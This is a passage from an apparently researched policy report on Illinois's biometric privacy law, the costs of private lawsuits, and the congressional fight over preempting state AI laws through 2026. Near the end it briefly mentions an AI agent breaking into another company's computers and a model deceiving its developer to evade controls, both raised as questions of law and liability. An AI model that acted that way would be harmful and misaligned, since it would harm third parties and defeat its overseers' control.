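Holland & Knight's state and federal figures add up to 101 cases in 2018 and 368 in 2019, so filings more than tripled. These totals may count some cases twice, because defendants often move class actions from state to federal court. Harger's database seems to have missed most of the 2018 cases, which made the jump look about four times as large. The reprinted figures show state filings rising from 3 in 2016 to 58 in 2017, so lawyers were already suing under BIPA well before the Illinois Supreme Court ruled on injury.

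The studies agree that workers brought most of the cases, though Fensom and colleagues put the workers' share at only 58%. Their study covered only federal courts, and Harger reports that most timekeeping suits stayed in state court. Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers may sue more often because they have less freedom to refuse a scan. An employee who refuses to use the time clock may not get paid, whereas a shopper can skip a virtual try-on tool.

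The yearly rate of filings fell by about two-thirds after the amendment, even though people could still sue without showing injury. The defense firm Duane Morris counted 427 suits in 2024 and 107 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* (2025). The drop suggests that the way damages added up had encouraged many of the suits.

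The drop may have other causes. Many employers had probably fixed their consent forms by then, and courts had narrowed the act, for example by excluding some biometric data of health care workers. One lawyer quoted by Biometric Update said that most cases had already been settling on a per-person basis and that settlement demands had barely changed.

The amendment has not changed the industry's view. *The Illinois Challenge* (Silverman and Appel, 2026), another paper for the Institute for Legal Reform, still calls BIPA a "national posterchild for litigation abuse". Silverman and Appel work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the same defense firm as Goldberg and Hansen.

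### What defenders credit to BIPA

Clearview AI built a face recognition app from billions of photographs it had copied from social media without permission. In May 2020 it ended its contracts with private clients in Illinois, hoping to avoid an injunction and large damages under BIPA, the law professor Hartzog writes in *BIPA*. It could keep serving the police. Hartzog argues that only private suits have seriously deterred abusive uses of biometrics.

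Clearview is a difficult case for people who want to require proof of injury. Someone whose face is in its database has usually lost no money and may never find out they are in it. If the law had required proof of harm beyond the violation itself, private lawsuits would have been much less of a threat to Clearview.

Other companies withdrew features. Google stopped offering Illinois users of its Nest cameras a tool that recognizes familiar faces, which Harger counts as a loss to consumers. The withdrawal could equally show that BIPA works, since the cameras would otherwise scan people who had never agreed to it. But a homeowner can hardly get a signed release from every visitor, so in practice BIPA may rule out a product that many people would like. Meta disabled some camera filters in Illinois and also in Texas, where private individuals cannot sue under the state's biometric law, so private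 suits are evidently not the only thing that makes companies change their products.

Hartzog has doubts about BIPA too. Companies can get almost anyone to click "I agree", and once they have consent, BIPA does little to limit what they do with the data. The 2024 amendment made consent easier to collect by allowing electronic signatures.

### Texas and the attorney general

Texas passed a biometric law soon after Illinois but let only the attorney general enforce it. The state brought no case under the law until 2022, when it sued Meta. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, then the largest privacy settlement any single state had obtained. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in May 2025, in a settlement that also covered location tracking and private browsing.

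These cases show that public enforcement can be expensive even for the largest companies. Meta's payment to Texas was more than twice Facebook's $650 million settlement in Illinois, though Texas has about two and a half times as many people. Texas businesses with fingerprint time clocks did not face the thousands of suits that Illinois businesses faced.

The Illinois suits against Facebook began in 2015, however, seven years before Texas acted, and users received some of the money directly. A Texas warehouse worker whose employer took a fingerprint without consent had to rely on the attorney general to act. Texas may also have benefited from private plaintiffs testing similar claims first, so its record doesn't show how well public enforcement would have worked without the Illinois suits.

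### How far BIPA predicts what an AI statute would do

An AI law with BIPA's terms could easily have similar results. A missing chatbot notice, like a missing consent form, affects every user in the same way, and under those terms nobody would have to prove a loss. But California's and Oregon's companion chatbot laws allow only injured people to sue, which would exclude most of the people who could sue under BIPA.

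Both laws still set damages at $1,000 "per violation", similar to the wording that caused the problem in *Cothron*. If an injured user had 500 conversations without a required notice, a court might have to choose between awarding $1,000 and $500,000. Legislators can avoid this by stating that each person can recover only once, as Illinois did 16 years after passing its law.

BIPA may understate the risk in one respect. An employer could comply by getting a form signed, and the court in *Rosenbach* thought compliance would probably cost little. A company that has to take "reasonable care" to prevent an AI system from discriminating can't be sure it has done enough. But judges are less likely to allow a class action over such a duty, because the system may have treated each applicant differently.

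BIPA already applies to some AI products. According to Ferrero, no suits against employers in 2021 involved AI voice or face recognition software, but over a third did in 2023. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Millions of Illinois Apple users can sue over facial recognition* that in June 2026 a federal judge let a class action proceed on behalf of millions of Apple users in Illinois. Even with one recovery per person, damages of $1,000 each would total $2 billion for a class of two million. The amendment therefore protects employers much better than companies with huge numbers of users.

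In October 2026 an Illinois resident, Cesar Padilla, sued over Grok, the chatbot operated by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that Padilla uploaded selfies, asked for images including a professional headshot, and alleges that Grok captured his faceprint without written consent. The company may be able to argue that editing a face is different from identifying a person. A federal court accepted a similar defense in 2024 when it dismissed a suit over software that X used to scan images for nudity, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*. The plaintiff in that case had not alleged that the software's digital codes identified anyone in the pictures.

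## The patchwork of state laws and the campaign for federal preemption

A company with customers across the country may have to follow the laws of all 50 states, not just BIPA. Industry groups argue that the differing requirements raise costs, that private lawsuits make the differences worse, and that Congress should override state laws with a single national standard.

### How differing laws raise costs

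Suppose one state requires a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine at the start of each conversation, another requires a reminder every three hours, and another requires one every hour. A company can comply everywhere by giving the notice at the start and then every hour. But it still has to pay lawyers to read three statutes, and users in the more lenient states get reminders that their own laws don't require. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complain that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws".

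A company can't comply with every state's law by following the strictest rule if two states' rules contradict each other, for example if one requires companies to keep chat transcripts for audits and another requires them to delete the transcripts. Such conflicts would be the best argument for a national rule, but Crenshaw and Richards don't identify any. They cite the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, most of which never became law.

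Private suits add another source of variation. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, argued that courts in different districts may interpret the same privacy law differently, which would undermine even a national standard. In California's pen register suits, for example, federal and state judges disagreed about the same words. But enforcement by attorneys general can also vary, because their cases go before judges too and the 50 attorneys general can disagree with one another. Private suits mostly bring more questions to court sooner, which at first produces conflicting rulings that appeals courts can then settle.

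### What the cost estimates measure

The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork is $1 trillion over ten years. It comes from a January 2022 report on privacy laws, not AI laws, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The report compared 50 different state privacy laws with a single federal one and attributed $200 billion of the cost to small businesses. TechNet (2024) used the estimate in a letter to the Senate about privacy and AI, when only 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws.

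Those laws may also differ less than the estimate suggests. Crenshaw praised the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, for copying a "consensus" approach that 20 states had already enacted. If 20 states have nearly the same law, a company that complies with one nearly complies with the rest. State privacy regulators cite this similarity to argue against preemption. The expensive differences probably come from a few stricter states, such as Maryland, which limits companies to collecting the data they need for a product the customer requested.

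The Chamber's job-loss projections do concern AI. Crenshaw and Richards began with a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 AI law. The Chamber then used an economic model to extend the law's effects to the whole country. In its lower projection, small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17% and the country loses 92,000 jobs. In its higher projection, productivity falls by 1% and the country loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP. The higher job-loss figure is nearly eight times the lower one, so the result depends heavily on the assumed loss of productivity.

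Both projections assume that Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, so they don't measure the cost of a patchwork of differing state laws. A federal law with the same terms would cost just as much. The projections also don't measure the cost of private suits, because the Colorado law had no private right of action. Crenshaw and Richards acknowledge this indirectly when they write that the numbers "could skyrocket" if states allowed class actions.

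Crenshaw and Richards also report that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. They suggest that the 29.2 million small businesses outside California would face significant costs to operate in every state, and give a local coffee shop as an example. Crenshaw's later statement estimates that the rules will cost at least $4.8 billion in total over ten years. At $16,377 per business per year, that is the cost for about 29,000 businesses. California's privacy act would apply to few coffee shops, because it generally covers only companies with more than about $26 million in annual revenue or with data on at least 100,000 residents or households.

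The Chamber's survey found that 65% of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from other states' laws. This shows that the worry is common, but not how much the laws cost businesses.

### Why preemption and private suits get bargained over together

Congress could pass a federal law that overrides state laws or one that leaves them in place, and either kind could let people sue or leave enforcement to officials. In the long fight over a federal privacy law, however, Republicans have mostly wanted preemption and Democrats have mostly wanted private suits, so negotiators have tried to trade one for the other.

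The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 would have overridden many state privacy laws in exchange for letting people sue over most of its own provisions. TechNet opposed the private right of action and considered the preemption too weak, partly because the draft preserved Illinois's BIPA and a private right under California law. A company could therefore have faced new federal suits while still facing the Illinois ones. The bill never reached a vote in either chamber.

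TechNet also objected to the words "covered by". The draft overrode only state laws covered by its provisions, and the Supreme Court has interpreted similar wording to mean that federal rules must substantially deal with the same subject as a state law to override it. If the federal law said nothing about how long a company may keep chat transcripts, a state could still regulate that under "covered by". The broader phrase TechNet preferred, "related to", would probably override the state's rule without putting a federal one in its place.

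The SECURE Data Act's preemption clause uses the phrase "related to," and the bill leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. The Chamber supports both provisions. The bill requires companies to get consent before processing biometric data, much as BIPA does. But if it preempted BIPA, an Illinois worker whose employer failed to get consent could no longer sue over it.

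### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025, before Congress had passed an AI law of its own, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing theirs. They put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214 on May 22. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and provisions that carried criminal penalties.

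A negligence suit over a chatbot would probably have survived the ban, because negligence law applies to everyone. Suits under AI-specific statutes were less certain to survive. The ban covered only enforcement by a state, but a state court's order to pay damages to a private plaintiff arguably counts as state enforcement. The exemption for general laws also listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone, which suggests that the drafters wanted to block those suits. California's companion chatbot law, which passed a few months later, would have been an obvious target.

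Senator Ted Cruz led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws, with support from large technology companies and business groups. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported a moratorium, although he had signed his state's AI law. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed it. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and six attorneys general wrote separately to Senate leaders that the moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum", since Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it with a federal law. They called concerns about a patchwork of state laws "overstated".

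Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around this rule, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost.

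### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump directed federal agencies to pressure states instead. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that had them ineligible for some broadband funding. The FTC was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.

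Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. The task force's first case was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's AI law. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later.

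The case moved quickly partly because only the attorney general could enforce the law. If residents had also been able to sue, an agreement with the attorney general would not have stopped them, and xAI would have had a harder time identifying whom to sue before the law was enforced. A private right of action can make a state law harder to suspend, which gives companies another reason to oppose private enforcement.

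Jung doubts that litigation can stop states from regulating AI, because each suit challenges one law and the challenger has to prove that law invalid. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

### a16z's division between development and use

In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) proposes that Congress take the lead in regulating how companies develop models, while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders, in areas such as consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety. States would also keep the power to "adjudicate tort claims", meaning suits over injuries, such as those caused by negligence. In negligence cases, a16z wants judges to consider whether the company had put safeguards in place in good faith.

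The roadmap takes no position on private rights of action. A state law that let people sue over harmful uses of AI would seem to fit a16z's division between use and development. A suit that blames an injury on how a company trained its model would be harder to classify, because the jury would be judging development. The roadmap's protection for tort claims suggests that a16z would let that suit proceed.

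A16z also argues that many state AI bills may already be unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even if Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

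The main obstacle to this argument is a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. According to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), the Court emphasized that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The paper, written for a16z, argues that AI startups often lack those choices. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't keep it out of California, and might face liability there without doing any business in the state.

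This concern is reasonable for open models but applies much less to companion chatbots, whose operators can usually estimate a user's location and show a different notice. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves see no constitutional problem with a New York proposal to make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals.

### Federal bills in 2026

The Great American AI Act made nearly the same distinction as a16z between developing and deploying AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated how companies deploy AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded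 that the draft would not affect companion chatbot laws but could override the frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The draft would have changed very little for private suits because the laws at risk were the states' frontier laws, which mostly leave enforcement to attorneys general. An injured user could still have sued under California's chatbot law, but New York's attorney general might have lost the power to fine a frontier developer.

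Safety advocates opposed the preemption even when they liked other parts of the draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but "net-negative" because it overrode so much state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Anthropic, which would have had to follow the federal rules, wanted courts to interpret preemption narrowly, according to Jung.

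Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving rules on deployment and use to the states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

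Other proposals that autumn still combined new federal duties with preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care helps an injured person only if the law also lets that person sue over a breach. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web (October 2026), it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in the same month a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by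 AI to sue developers.

The November elections made preemption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Congress that meets in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats had worried Republicans would pass their own bill before the new Congress met. But as of December 4, none of the three leading frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

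One of the three is a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan released without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It would now set a federal minimum that states can exceed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Because both bills would leave stronger state laws in place, people could still bring the private suits those laws allow.

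The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could be liable, for instance, if its AI agent broke into another company's computers. This liability is for harm to someone else, so it has little in common with the no-injury suits that industry groups criticize most. The draft would also include civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

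A federal floor doesn't resolve the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and may add to the patchwork. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the Great American AI Act defined a "critical safety incident" differently from the California and New York laws. The federal definition did not require actual harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. If all of these laws applied, a developer would have to check each incident against more than one definition.

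### Whether states should wait for Congress

Supporters of state laws reply that states are acting because Congress has not. Perault and Ramaswamy, who want Congress to lead, report that states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024 while Congress enacted none. They argue that congressional inaction doesn't give states unlimited power. But companies that want one national rule need Congress to write it, and preempting state laws without writing one would leave no specific rule on the subject.

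The state privacy regulators who opposed the moratorium pointed to federal laws on medical and financial privacy, which set minimum protections and let states add to them. California added its own and still has one of the world's largest economies. This shows that a large state can prosper with stricter rules, though it gives little evidence of what those rules cost a small company elsewhere.

Preemption can also undercut the industry's claim that existing law already protects people, because much of that law is state law, including negligence, product liability and most consumer protection claims. The two positions are compatible if Congress overrides only AI-specific statutes and clearly preserves everything else, as a16z proposes and the Great American AI Act mostly did. The Chamber's positions are harder to reconcile. In November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards wrote that states should continue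 to enforce their privacy laws, but seven months later Crenshaw asked Congress to override state laws related to privacy.

The wording of a preemption clause can decide whether an injured person has any claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on such devices, and the Supreme Court held that this blocked his negligence and product liability claims because a duty enforced by a jury is also a requirement. The statute gave him no federal claim for damages. A federal AI law with similar wording could block the same kinds of suits, which the industry says make a new private right of action unnecessary.
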